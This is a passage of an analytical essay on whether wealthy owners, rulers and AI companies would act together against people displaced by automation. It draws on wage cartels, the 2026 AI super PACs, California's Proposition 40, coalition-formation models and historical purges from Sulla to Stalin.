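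The companies could enforce the agreements privately because they were few and cheating was easy to detect. A recruiter who wanted to poach an Apple engineer had to contact him, and the engineer might tell his boss. In emails that Gibson quotes, Steve Jobs of Apple complained to Eric Schmidt of Google about a Google recruiter, and Schmidt answered that Google would dismiss her "within the hour".

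The state eventually punished the companies for colluding, but not severely. The workers lost at least $2.56 billion, according to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, of an earlier version of the research. The companies paid $435 million to settle the workers' lawsuit, at most about 17 cents for every dollar lost. A company that expected to pay so little might reasonably collude again.

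English landowners did worse after the Black Death, which killed between a third and a half of the population in 1348 and 1349. Surviving workers could demand much higher pay, and Parliament, in which landowners were powerful, passed the Statute of Labourers in 1351 to keep wages at pre-plague levels. Royal justices fined large numbers of workers for taking more but rarely punished the employers who offered it, although an ordinance of 1349 allowed for this. Landowners with crops to harvest kept outbidding one another, and some hid the extra pay by paying it in food. The law may have slowed the rise in pay for a generation, but labourers' real wages had roughly doubled by the middle of the fifteenth century.

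Punishing workers can hold down wages. Until 1875, British workers could be imprisoned for breaking their contracts. Naidu and Yuchtman found in *Coercive Contract Enforcement* that after Parliament abolished the penalty, wages rose more in the counties that had prosecuted more people. But industrial Britain had much better courts and police than medieval England, and a contract tied a worker to one employer, whereas a general wage ceiling required every employer in the country to comply.

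Employers have managed to act together when there were few of them and each could see what the others were doing, or when the state punished those who broke ranks. Rich people who wanted to harm displaced people over a long period would probably need the state too, at least to keep some of their own group from breaking away. Their ability to act together would therefore depend heavily on whether they agreed about what the state should do.

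### Do the rich agree with one another?

American social scientists have argued about this since the 1950s. In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills claimed that the people at the top of big companies, the armed forces and the federal government formed a single group. He thought they tended to see things the same way, without needing to conspire, because they came from similar backgrounds and moved between one another's institutions.

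The political scientist Robert Dahl thought Mills had shown only that such people *could* rule if they acted together. Showing that they did would require checking whether the same people kept winning real disputes. Dahl did this for the city of New Haven in *Who Governs?* (1961) and found that different people influenced redevelopment, schools and party nominations. His critics Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied that the powerful may also keep some issues from ever coming up for a decision, which a study of decisions will miss. The objection is fair, but when an issue never comes up, it is hard to tell whether a united elite blocked it or the public didn't care about it.

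The sociologist Mark Mizruchi argued in *The Fracturing of the American Corporate Elite* (2013) that large American companies have become less able to act together. In his account, their heads were fairly united in the decades after the Second World War. Strong unions and an active government pressed them to compromise, and they could settle their differences on the boards of the big banks. They accepted taxes and social programmes they didn't much like for the sake of stability. By the end of the 1980s, the unions were weak, the banks had lost their central position and a wave of takeovers had removed many of the old executives. Since then, he argues, companies have been good at winning favours for themselves but have struggled to act for business as a whole.

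If Mizruchi is right, a divided elite is not necessarily safer than a united one. The united elite was more moderate, largely because workers and the government could put pressure on it, and mass displacement would remove the pressure from workers. A divided elite would find it hard to organise either an attack on displaced people or support for them, since each company would lobby to have somebody else pay the tax for that support.

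### The AI industry's rival political funds

The 2026 American elections provide more recent evidence, and some of it supports Dahl. The AI industry paid for two opposing networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. OpenAI president Greg Brockman, venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and others funded Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $40 million to its rival, Public First, according to The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* Meta set up separate funds for state elections.

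The networks disagreed about who should regulate AI and how strictly. The Los Angeles Times' *I got crushed* (2026) reports that OpenAI wants only the federal government to regulate it, while Anthropic wants stricter rules and supports states that have passed their own. Public First spent more than $63 million and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026). In a New York primary, Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing Alex Bores, who had written the state's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

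Leading the Future then had trouble keeping its donors. After many OpenAI employees objected, Brockman withdrew a second gift of $25 million, and the investor Ron Conway said he wouldn't give again. Some of the politicians it supported were unreliable too. It spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, but he backed state AI rules that its funders opposed.

So the industry did not act together, and the side with less popular views couldn't count on its own employees. But the split was narrower than one might guess from the sums involved. As NDTV Profit notes, both networks promote AI and draw largely on technology money. They disagreed about safety rules, not about whether the owners of AI should give up part of their wealth, which is closer to what California voted on.

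### The California billionaire tax

Proposition 40 would have imposed a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of California's billionaires, mostly to pay for healthcare after federal cuts. The economists Jasper Boll, Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman estimated that it would raise at least $107 billion. Saez and Zucman had helped design the tax. Researchers at the Hoover Institution estimated that it would raise closer to $40 billion because some billionaires had already left California.

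The campaign against it looked much like the last row of the table above. Of about 260 billionaires who would have owed the tax, only 30 or their spouses had given money by late October, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The millions spent by California billionaires against Prop. 40* (2026). Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million, more than a third of what billionaires had contributed individually. His tax bill might have been about $13 billion, according to Mint's *Sergey Brin may be asked to pay $13 billion wealth tax*, so the gift made financial sense if it raised the chance of defeating the tax by more than 0.8 percentage points. If he thought his move to Nevada gave him an even chance of owing nothing, the gift had to raise the chance of defeat by 1.6 points. Someone with $1.1 billion would have owed about $55 million, so even a $1 million gift would have had to raise the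 chance of defeat by nearly 2 points, which is a lot to expect from less than 0.3% of the final budget.

Wealthy opponents of California's proposed billionaire tax, Proposition 40, gave $378.4 million, while supporters raised $33.5 million, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). Voters rejected the tax by 52.8% to 47.2% in the count at the time. They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, a countermeasure funded by the billionaires. It bans new state taxes on financial assets, and only another popular vote can undo it, according to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*. The donors' money therefore also bought protection against future taxes, including for the 230 or so billionaires who had given nothing to the campaign.

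Not every billionaire objected to the tax. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, who might have owed close to $10 billion, said in May that he preferred lower taxes but didn't mind paying them, according to Fore (2026), in *As Jensen Huang watches his $136 billion wealth tumble*. This didn't stop the campaign against the tax, which needed large donors but not the support of every billionaire. To offset Brin's money, another billionaire would have had to spend heavily on the other side. Nearly all of the supporters' money came from a single healthcare union, as the Los Angeles Times' *A butter knife against a nuclear arsenal* (2026) reported. This imbalance is likely to recur because billionaires who fight such a tax are protecting billions of their own, while any who campaign for it are spending their own money for other people's benefit.

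Democrats and unions were divided over the tax, however, so the result was not a victory of billionaires over everyone else. The state Democratic Party and the main labour federation supported the tax, as did the economists Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz. The Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it, along with the teachers' union, the California Medical Association and Planned Parenthood's California affiliates. Many of these opponents feared that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their income tax. According to a Stanford study cited by CBS News, those who had already left held 30% of the state's billionaire wealth. Each billionaire could leave without consulting the others, so part of the pressure on the state required no coordination.

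Money also has limited influence on voters. The economist John Matsusaka, quoted by Jefferson Public Radio, says campaign spending doesn't change people's core values but can exploit their uncertainty, especially when their own party is divided. The billionaire Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money running for governor and didn't get past the primary, according to IBTimes UK's *Voters Probably Think There Are More Republicans* (2026).

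Californians also voted to keep a higher tax on incomes above about $371,000, and voters in Washington and Colorado backed higher taxes on incomes over $1 million. Opponents spent far less on the Washington and Colorado measures than on Proposition 40. Olson's theory may explain the difference. A tax on high incomes falls on many thousands of people, few of whom would lose enough to fund a campaign, whereas four people would have paid 40% of the billionaire tax. If automation put most wealth in the hands of a few owners, more taxes would fall mainly on a few people with enough at stake to fund a campaign against them.

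A company may even pay to raise taxes on the rich if it expects to benefit. In 2022 the ride-hailing company Lyft gave at least $45 million to support a California ballot measure that would have taxed incomes over $2 million to subsidise electric cars (Fox Business, *California voters reject a tax-the-rich ballot measure in midterm elections*, 2022). The state was about to require most of Lyft's drivers to use electric cars. Billionaire donors opposed the measure, and it failed. Companies that need customers might similarly side with displaced people, but only for as long as they sold things to people without wages.

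### From low wages to violence

In all of these cases, acting together was profitable and not very dangerous. The technology companies risked a fine and some embarrassment. The billionaires who fought Proposition 40 broke no law, and may sincerely have believed that they were protecting the state's budget. An owner who helped pay for mass killing, however, would risk prison or death if the plot failed. Most people would also find the idea horrifying, so someone willing to sign a no-poaching agreement might well report such a plot to the police.

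In the South African and Southern cases, police and prisons enforced the labour laws, and employers were comfortable with this for generations, partly because other people did the arresting and beating. The rich may therefore tolerate a lot of violence on their behalf if it is legal and they don't have to watch it. But those employers wanted the workers alive and at work, and nobody needs a wage cartel once machines do the work. The history of such cartels shows that owners can act together against their employees, but it is little evidence of whether they would join in killing people they don't employ.

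## Would the moderately rich refuse because they fear being next?

A landlord who would join a wage cartel might still refuse to help attack displaced people, even if he cared nothing for them, for fear that he could be attacked next. If the people who control governments, leading AI companies and armed force needed the moderately rich to help, or at least to stay silent, this fear might protect everyone.

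### The argument

Suppose the top group, meaning the people with that control, proposes to seize displaced people's homes and drive them into camps. A landlord with a thousand flats might reason like this:

1. At present the state doesn't take the homes of people who have broken no law. After the attack, that rule will have an exception, and the officials, databases and camps will be ready for another one.
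2. If the top group ever came for his flats, displaced people might vote or fight on his side. After the attack they couldn't.
3. The moderately rich would then be the weakest group left, and each of them has more to take than a displaced person had.
4. He should therefore refuse now, and so should everyone else in his position.
5. If the top group can't act without them, there will be no attack.

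The economist Robin Hanson set out much of this in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers* (2009), a blog post about whether robots would exterminate humans. Short people could in principle get together and kill all the tall people, he notes, but then blond people might be next. The first attack is hard to organise, so the victims must have enough to make it worthwhile. But it makes later attacks easier to organise, so each potential attacker has to weigh the added danger to himself. The victims can also defend themselves. If they live and work among the attackers, they will probably hear about the plan early and can suggest attacking somebody else instead.

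Hanson's main evidence is that societies don't kill retired people to avoid supporting them. This evidence is weaker than it looks because almost everyone expects to be old one day and has parents who already are, whereas a landlord may not expect ever to be poor. Hanson also concedes that violence is more common between groups that live apart, and mass displacement would end work, one of the main places where rich and poor people deal with each other. Family ties would remain, however, and if nobody could sell their labour, many of the landlord's cousins and old friends would be displaced, as would his children if he left them nothing.

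A landlord who accepts the argument still needs to know whether he would be next and whether refusing would stop anyone. Both depend on how much power each group has.

### Who would be next?

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2006; published version 2008), Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin worked out which groups survive when nobody can make a binding promise. Each player in their model has some power, which can stand for guns, money or followers. In the simplest version, any coalition with more than half of the total power can remove everyone else, by killing them or taking away their power and income. The survivors share the income in proportion to their power, unless some of them now have more than half of the remaining power and remove the others.

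The removals end when the survivors are a self-enforcing coalition. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *The Political Economics of Non-democracy*, restate the rule in a survey of research on dictatorships. Let *w*(*N*) be the combined power of a group *N*. A smaller group *M* inside it can remove the others if:

*w*(*M*) > *w*(*N*) / 2

*N* is stable if it contains no *M* that meets this condition and is also stable.

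That sounds circular, but it can be built up from the smallest case. One person alone is stable. Two people are stable only if they are exactly equal, because otherwise the stronger will remove the weaker. Three people are stable if none of them is stronger than the other two put together. Any two of them could remove the third, but the stronger of the two could then remove the weaker, so the weaker refuses for fear of being next.

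The first two rows of the table are this report's own examples. They apply the paper's rule to displaced people, using invented numbers and treating each group as one player. The last row is the paper's example.

| Power of each player | Who survives | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Displaced 4, moderately rich 7, top group 10 | All three | If any two joined forces, the weaker of them would be next |
| Displaced 2, moderately rich 7, top group 10 | The top group | It is stronger than the other two together |
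| 2, 4, 7 and 10 | 4, 7 and 10 | None of these three is stronger than the other two together |

In the first row, the moderately rich and the top group have 17 of the 21 units of power, enough to remove the displaced. The moderately rich refuse because they would then face the top group alone, with 7 units against 10. The displaced and the moderately rich could also remove the top group, since their combined 11 units are more than half of 21. But the displaced refuse because they would then face the moderately rich with 4 units against 7. The fear of being next therefore also protects the top group from a revolt.

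In the second row, automation has cut the power of the displaced to 2, so the top group has 10 and the others have 9 combined. The moderately rich can see what is coming, but refusing to take part makes no difference. To be safe, they would have had to keep the displaced above 3, or raise their own power above 8, before the top group was ready to act. The top group could also overpower the others while the displaced still had 4, by raising its own power from 10 to more than 11, as obedient autonomous weapons might allow.

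The third row is the worst for the argument. The three stronger players can remove the weakest and then stop. The player with 10 would like to go on and rule alone, but the other two have 11 between them, and neither would help him remove the other because the helper would be next. These two therefore have nothing to fear from removing the weakest player, so they have no selfish reason to protect him. The weakest player could represent a minority of displaced people, such as foreigners, and the player with 4 could represent the other displaced people.

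In the model, fear of being next protects a group only if removing it would upset the balance of power among everyone else. A group may be too weak to be protected this way. If the displaced have almost no power, removing them hardly changes how anyone else would fare in a fight.

The third row assumes that removing the weakest player leaves the others' relative strength unchanged. That would be true if the survivors divided the victim's 2 units of power in proportion to what they already had. If the strongest player got more than 1.5 of those units, he would have more than 11.5, the other two would have less than 11.5 between them, and he could remove them both. Landlords would therefore need to know who would get the seized land and who would command the police units formed to seize it, because an attack that looked safe beforehand might leave them vulnerable.

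The exact numbers are not very reliable. Egorov and Sonin show that a group of players with equal power is stable only if its size is one less than a power of two (1, 3, 7, 15 and so on). By this rule, 8,191 of the 10,000 owners in *The benevolence of the butcher* would remove the other 1,809 and then stop. No real group of rich people would behave like that. A more believable prediction is that when promises aren't binding, rulers keep more allies than they need, because a bare majority could go on shrinking. Egorov and Sonin cite studies consistent with this, which found that African ruling coalitions are relatively large and represent ethnic groups in proportion.

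### How afraid would they have to be?

The players in the model know for certain what will happen after each removal. A real landlord would have to guess. In the first row, the moderately rich begin with 7/21 of all income, or about 33%. If they help to remove the displaced, their share rises to 7/17, or about 41%, until somebody removes them. Let *q* be the probability that this happens straight afterwards. Helping increases their expected income if:

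(1 − *q*) × 7/17 > 7/21

This is true when *q* is below about 19%. So a landlord who cares only about money would refuse if he thought his chance of being next was one in four, but not if he thought it was one in ten. A landlord who expected to die as well as lose his flats would presumably refuse even if he thought the chance was much lower.

Delay can make helping the top group worthwhile, just as doubt can. Suppose a moderately rich man is certain that the group will eventually turn on him, but he discounts future income at 5% a year. He would still gain by helping if his turn were more than about 34 years away, and a man of 70 with no heirs might not care about a loss that distant.

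The same three economists later applied their ideas to military juntas. If the members are short-sighted enough, the junta shrinks to one-man rule, as the economist Gordon Tullock had predicted. Members who look ahead may try to give up some of their power so that the others will keep them in the junta. A landlord would probably struggle to do this convincingly, because anyone he gave his flats to would have even more reason to keep him out of the coalition.

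Stalin's officials show how badly people can judge who will be attacked next. In 1930 and 1931 the Soviet state deported about 1.8 million peasants as "kulaks", supposedly rich peasants who exploited others. Many members of the Central Committee that the Communist Party elected in 1934 had helped to carry out or defend this policy. According to Nikita Khrushchev's 1956 count, Stalin's police arrested and shot 98 of the committee's 139 full and candidate members. These officials were next, or nearly so, but they had not refused to help attack the peasants. Some believed in the policy. By the time others understood the danger, the police answered to Stalin and it was too risky to object.

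The model also treats each group as a single player. The moderately rich are one player with a power of 7, but there would be millions of them, and they would have the same collective action problem as Olson's wheat farmers. Unlike the farmers, the first to speak out in parliament or refuse to hand over their tenants' names would risk prison.

Fear can also make people obey. If a landlord thinks the attack will happen whatever he does, refusing won't save the displaced but may well make him a target. Helping might keep him safe a little longer. Egorov and Sonin describe two theories with similar implications. In one, members of a ruling coalition stay loyal because a challenger who won might not include them in his own coalition. In the other, a model by Roger Myerson, a ruler gets the best service from his supporters by combining rewards with random purges. In both cases, supporters are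 more useful to the ruler because they know they could lose everything.

Refusing is fairly safe for the landlords only if most of them refuse, so a shared belief that others will refuse matters at least as much as the fear of being next. This is a coordination game like the one between the two security chiefs. A ruler can try to stop the landlords from refusing together by arresting the first few people who object.

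### Promises that make outsiders less safe

Outside the model, people can sometimes make binding promises, and these could make the displaced less safe. If the top group could bind itself never to harm the landlords, for example through a court that protected landlords and nobody else, the result in the first row would change. The landlords would have a reason to join in removing the displaced, because the two groups could stop there. The top group's share would rise from about 48% to 59% and the landlords' from 33% to 41%.

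In another of Myerson's models, a leader's lieutenants won't support him unless they can be sure of their rewards, so he accepts constitutional limits on his power, which they enforce by abandoning him if he breaks them. Such limits may do nothing for people outside the regime. Gehlbach and Keefer, whose work Egorov and Sonin also summarise, explain ruling parties in a similar way. Party members hear about it when the leaders take another member's property, and they have a reason to resist because they could be next, but nobody else finds out when the leaders take an outsider's property. The party therefore makes its members safer from the leaders without protecting outsiders.

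Members don't need a promise if they can see that the attackers will stop at a line that leaves them safe. Race and citizenship work well as such lines because people can't easily change them and others can usually check them. A Nazi decree of November 1935 defined who was a Jew mainly by their grandparents' religion, so most Germans could work out from a few parish records that the new laws were not aimed at them. In the Gulf monarchies, a citizen who sees the government deport a migrant worker has no reason to think he will be deported too.

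A dividing line based on wealth would protect the moderately rich much less than one based on nationality. There is no obvious gap between the poorest landlord and the richest displaced person, and a ruler who attacks everyone with less than $1 million this year can raise the limit to $5 million next year. Soviet officials stretched the word "kulak" in this way, applying it to peasants with a couple of cows and to some who owned nothing but had annoyed someone with influence. The moderately rich would have more to fear from an attack on "the unproductive" than from an attack on foreigners, because "unproductive" would describe most of them once machines did all the work.

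Rulers who understood this would start with a group that had a clear boundary. They might later use the same camps and databases on others, but the landlords' fear would do little to protect the first victims. Without such a boundary, a ruler could try to pay one group to tolerate harm to another.

### Would shared property law protect the weak?

Hanson thinks that law can protect the weak as well as the strong. He argues this in "Prefer Law to Values", which Hanania's *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live* lists among Hanson's main writings on the dangers of AI. Hanson compares the arrival of robots far more capable than humans to retiring abroad. A retiree has few skills to offer his new country, but he can live well there if its people respect his property. They can do this without loving him or sharing his values, as long as they apply the same law to him that they use to keep the peace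 among themselves.

For rich people, the argument is that they need property law because they would otherwise have to defend what they own from each other. Breaking that law to rob the poor would gain them fairly little and weaken a rule that protects their own wealth. If a landlord's title to his flats depends on the same register as a displaced family's title to its house, he has a reason to defend that register. In AXRP's *44* (2025), an AI safety podcast episode, the law professor Peter Salib applies a related idea to AIs, arguing that they would be less likely to attack humans if they could make contracts, own property and sue people.

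This gives some protection to displaced people who own something, but many would own nothing. Someone with no savings or land could starve without anyone breaking a property law, and police would be enforcing property law if they removed him from someone else's field.

The larger difficulty is that the strong have often kept property secure among themselves while taking it from others. The Cherokee are a hard case for Hanson because they weren't especially isolated from their white neighbours. By the late 1820s they had a written constitution and a newspaper, and some of them ran plantations with slaves. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory. Georgia ignored the ruling and gave the land to its white citizens by lottery. In 1838 soldiers and militia drove out most of the roughly 16,000 Cherokee who remained, and perhaps 4,000 died in the camps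 or on the journey.

White landowners in Georgia didn't conclude that their own farms would be next, and they were right. They could vote, they sat on juries, and the state still needed their support. The lottery winners held good title to their land and could sell or bequeath it. A legal system can apparently deny protection to a very large group for decades without becoming less reliable for the people it does protect.

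Owners can also change the law instead of breaking it. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, the British Parliament passed thousands of acts to enclose common land, which ended many poor villagers' rights to graze animals or gather fuel there. Some villagers got compensation, and farming probably became more productive. But because landowners sat in Parliament and followed the proper procedure, the people who lost their rights could hardly protect themselves by appealing to respect for the law.

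Hanson is right that attacking people within a shared legal system is harder than attacking people outside it. He also recommends keeping the weaker party integrated with everyone else, which the Cherokee were not, since they couldn't vote in Georgia or testify there against white people. His argument is most reassuring when the displaced are citizens who own property under the same laws as the landlords, have a say in those laws, and can get a court's ruling enforced. But a ruler could take these protections away first, and it is much easier to take away some people's vote than to kill them.

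### What frightened elites have done

Egorov and Sonin apply the coalition model to the Soviet leadership around the time of Stalin's death. They give Stalin a power of 20, his security chief Lavrenti Beria 10, and Nikolai Bulganin, Georgy Malenkov and Khrushchev 5, 4 and 3. The other four have 22 between them, so together they could have removed Stalin. But the three weakest, with 12 between them, would then have removed Beria. In this account, Stalin was safe because Beria, fearing he would be next, would have refused to join the plot, and the other three were too weak to succeed without him.

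Stalin died in March 1953. Beria's colleagues had him arrested in June and shot in December, which fits the model. The remaining three should then have been stable, but Khrushchev had pushed Malenkov out of the premiership by 1955, defeated an attempt by Malenkov and others to remove him in 1957, and replaced Bulganin as premier in 1958. Khrushchev had the lowest number in the example and still ended up on top, largely because he controlled appointments in the party. The numbers were chosen to illustrate the theory, so this history doesn't test it, but it does show how quickly power can shift after everyone has judged who holds it.

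It is also the best evidence that frightened elites may protect other people. Stalin's heirs had all lived in fear of his police. Within weeks of his death they ordered the release of about 1.2 million prisoners, mostly ordinary convicts. Over the next few years they brought the secret police under party control and released most of the political prisoners. They had other motives too, since the camps drained state resources and each leader wanted to look better than his rivals. But a police force that could kill any citizen without a trial could also kill them, and they couldn't make themselves safe from it without making the public safer too. They even stopped killing one another. Malenkov was sent to run a power station in Kazakhstan, and Khrushchev got a pension when his colleagues removed him in 1964.

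The French deputies who overthrew Maximilien Robespierre in July 1794 also feared being next, but their revolt did much less for the poor. The Convention, France's elected assembly, had already let the revolutionary government execute several groups of deputies, including Georges Danton and his allies in April. A law passed in June made it easier to convict people and seemed to remove the deputies' remaining protection. On 26 July, Robespierre told the Convention that there were traitors among its members but refused to name them, so any deputy who had crossed him could suspect he was on the list. The next day the deputies shouted Robespierre down and had him arrested, and he was guillotined on the 28th.

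Fear of being next didn't save the earlier victims, because the deputies waited through several rounds of killings. They turned on Robespierre when he had made his threat so vague that nearly everyone felt it. Afterwards the Convention ended most of the Terror, which saved many lives. It also abolished price controls in December, just before a terrible winter. When hungry Parisians rose in the spring of 1795, it sent in the army, and its new constitution that year tied the right to choose deputies to property. The deputies had removed the danger to themselves and didn't see the hunger of the Paris poor as part of the same danger.

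The Roman general Sulla seems to have understood the value of naming his targets. After he captured Rome in 82 BC, his men killed so many people that nobody knew who was safe. According to Plutarch, a young senator asked him to say whom he meant to punish, so that those he meant to spare could stop worrying. Sulla put up a list of 80 names, and two more lists of 220 names each on the following days. Anyone could kill a person on these lists, called proscriptions, and claim a reward. The state confiscated and auctioned the victim's property.

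Sulla's first list of people to be killed must have come as a relief to everyone who wasn't on it. Later lists showed that they weren't safe, but by then each person who had been left off again had his own reason to keep quiet, and some were making money from the killings. Plutarch tells of Quintus Aurelius, who took no part in politics. He found his name on a list, cried out that his estate at Alba was to blame, and was killed soon afterwards.

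Mark Antony, Octavian and Lepidus issued new proscriptions in 43 BC, partly to settle scores and partly to pay their soldiers. Appian puts the number of victims at about 300 senators and 2,000 equestrians, the wealthy class just below them. Many of the victims were moderately rich in the sense that matters here, since they owned a great deal but commanded no troops. The triumvirs targeted them before the poor because the poor had nothing to take.

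This suggests that a ruler short of money would prefer the landlord's flats to displaced people's homes, which gives the landlord a good reason to oppose any ruler with a private army. But if the top group would target him whether or not it had attacked displaced people, he gains nothing by defending them unless they can help him fight.

The political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels make a more hopeful case in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014). They argue that democracy has come more often from the demands of newly wealthy groups, such as merchants and industrialists, than from the poor demanding a share of the wealth and the rich giving in to avoid a revolution, as a common theory holds. These new groups had no say in government and feared it would take their wealth, so they wanted elected parliaments as a defence against the ruler. In line with this, Ansell and Samuels find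 that democracy is more likely where incomes are unequal, which they take as a sign of rising new groups, and less likely where a few families hold most of the land.

Here, moderately rich people did stand up to the powerful because they feared expropriation, and the institutions they fought for eventually protected others, though this could take a long time. Britain's Reform Act of 1832 gave the vote to many middle-class men but to few workers. Two years later, the reformed Parliament passed a Poor Law meant to restrict most relief for the able-bodied poor to workhouses, where conditions were deliberately unpleasant. Workers had to campaign for another generation before many of them could vote.

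Those industrialists also had bargaining power that a landlord might lack under mass displacement. Egorov and Sonin describe a king who gives the middle class some power because they won't work hard or invest while he can rob them. He accepts a smaller share of a larger income. Even then he may refuse if he expects the middle class to go on to demand full democracy, so fear of the next step can block a good reform as well as a bad attack. If he does agree, it is because he can't run the factories without their owners. If machines managed the factories and the flats, a ruler could take both with little loss of income. The moderately rich would then have much less bargaining power, though they would still have as much reason to fear him.

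## Would governments and AI companies check one another?

Landlords with no troops could do little to stop a ruler who no longer needed them, though other people might do more. A ruler's supporters can desert him, foreign rivals can threaten him, and if his power rests on AI, he may depend on the companies that built it. But people who can obstruct a ruler won't necessarily do so for the sake of displaced people.

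### How many supporters a ruler needs

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out selectorate theory, which explains government policy by the number of people a leader has to please. The selectorate, *S*, is everyone who has an institutional say in choosing the leader. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2020) defines the winning coalition, *W*, as the smallest set of people whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a democracy, *S* is the adult citizens and *W* is roughly a majority of the voters. In a one-party state, *S* might be the party's members and *W* its central committee.

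A leader can reward his supporters with private goods that only they receive, such as cash or monopolies, or with public goods that everyone receives, such as clean water. In a simplified game taught by MIT OpenCourseWare, he has a fixed budget to spend on one or the other. Suppose he has $10 billion in a country of 10 million people, and spending it all on hospitals and clean water would give each person a benefit worth $3,000.

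| Supporters he needs (*W*) | Cash for each if he divides the budget among them | What they would prefer |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | $2,000 | Hospitals and clean water |
| 1 million | $10,000 | Cash |
| 10,000 | $1 million | Cash |
| 100 | $100 million | Cash |

The switch comes at about 3.3 million supporters. Below that number, "bad policy is good politics", in the words of lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2019).

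The ratio of *W* to *S* determines how much of the budget the leader can keep. Suppose he needs 10,000 supporters, and a rival offers to divide the whole $10 billion budget among a coalition of the same size. Each member would get $1 million, but a supporter who changes sides can't be sure of staying in the new coalition, because the rival can replace him with anyone in the selectorate. If the selectorate is a party of 1 million members, the supporter's chance of staying is 1 in 100, so the offer is worth $10,000 to him. The leader can match that for all 10,000 supporters with $100 million, or 1% of the budget. If the selectorate is a corps of 20,000 officers, the chance is 1 in 2, and the leader has to spend half the budget. He is therefore best off with a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, because his supporters are then easy to replace.

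Automation could shrink *W* by doing the work of the officials, police and soldiers whose cooperation a ruler now needs. In the table, the public loses everything when *W* falls from 5 million to 1 million, and nothing more when it falls from 10,000 to 100. The theory therefore implies that citizens of democracies have the most to lose. But replacing clerks with software doesn't change how many votes a president needs. His coalition shrinks only if he can ignore an election, which requires people or machines that will enforce his orders after he has lost.

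Automation might also make public goods more attractive to rulers. If robots built hospitals so cheaply that the same budget gave each citizen a benefit worth $30,000, a ruler would switch from cash payments to public goods at about 333,000 supporters instead of 3.3 million. This would happen only if the price of public goods fell faster than the price of the things supporters would buy with cash. If everything became ten times cheaper, the switch would still come at 3.3 million.

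The evidence for the theory is weaker than it first appeared. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, noted that the book's measure of *W* came from standard democracy scores and was closely correlated with democracy. The book's statistical method was supposed to separate the two, but in effect it left democracy out and credited its influence to *W*. When Clarke and Stone corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or reversed. The book had claimed that people live nearly 13.5 years longer under the largest coalitions than under the smallest, but they found that this estimate was more than four times too large. The data also couldn't be used to test the separate claim about *W*/*S*, because the measures of *W* and *W*/*S* were almost identical.

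Later support has come largely from the theory's creators. *Tanzania's Economic and Political Performance*, by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, compared districts within Tanzania, which removes many of the differences that complicate comparisons between countries. Districts with small winning coalitions got more maize vouchers and road construction, while those with larger ones got better access to healthcare and electricity. *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2023) found that leaders provide fewer public goods and freedoms the longer they stay in power, but that coalition size matters more.

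If Clarke and Stone are right, much of the protection democracy gives people comes from something other than the number of supporters a ruler needs, perhaps a free press or the habit of obeying courts. While those things lasted, people could be safer than the theory implies, even if their rulers needed the support of fewer people.

A government's response to unrest also seems to depend on where its money comes from. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that governments living on oil or foreign aid tended to react to the threat of revolution by restricting public goods that help people organise, such as freedom of assembly. Governments that depended on their citizens' work were more likely to expand these goods. A government living on taxes on machines would be in the same position as one living on oil or aid.

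### What mass armies did for ordinary people

Rulers have also needed people to fight other rulers. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) studied the armies of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it crossed, so a force of millions would soon have starved. Trains could carry enough food for such a force, and governments could then put up to 10% of their population in uniform. Each extra 1,000 kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more troops in wartime. Later, weapons that could hit distant targets precisely made huge armies less useful. Once great powers had cruise missiles, the share of their population they mobilised was more than one percentage point smaller, although Onorato and colleagues are less sure that the missiles caused this.

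That research explains the size of armies but not what soldiers got in return. On that question, *The Conscription of Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2010) argues that mobilisation for mass war led to demands for higher taxes on the rich. People said that if the state conscripted poor men, it should also conscript rich men's money. According to EuropeNow's review of their later book, *Taxing the Rich*, Scheve and Stasavage found little evidence that democracy by itself produced high taxes on the rich.

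Fairness may have mattered more than soldiers' bargaining power in persuading voters to tax the rich. But the fairness argument also depended on ordinary people doing the fighting, and a government that fought with drones would owe nobody compensation for conscription.

The end of mass armies has not been a disaster for ordinary people so far. The United States stopped drafting men in 1973, and most of Europe followed after the Cold War. Top tax rates fell sharply, as Scheve and Stasavage would expect, but social spending in rich countries rose from about 15% of national income in 1980 to about 20% now. However, people who were no longer needed as soldiers still had jobs as well as votes, while people displaced by automation would have only votes.

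### Does rivalry between states still help?

Rivalry between states used to give a king a reason to look after his peasants, because if he starved them he had fewer taxpayers and weaker recruits than his neighbours. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect national power to depend less on population and more on how capable a country's AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. If they are right, rivalry would give governments a reason to buy chips rather than look after people.

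Hendrycks and his co-authors also describe how rivals might restrain one another. If one state tried to dominate the others through AI, they could sabotage its data centres, first with cyberattacks and if necessary with missiles. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the leading powers are already in this position. The threat of sabotage could prevent one government from ruling the world, but a government that abandoned half its population without endangering other states would give them no such reason to attack.

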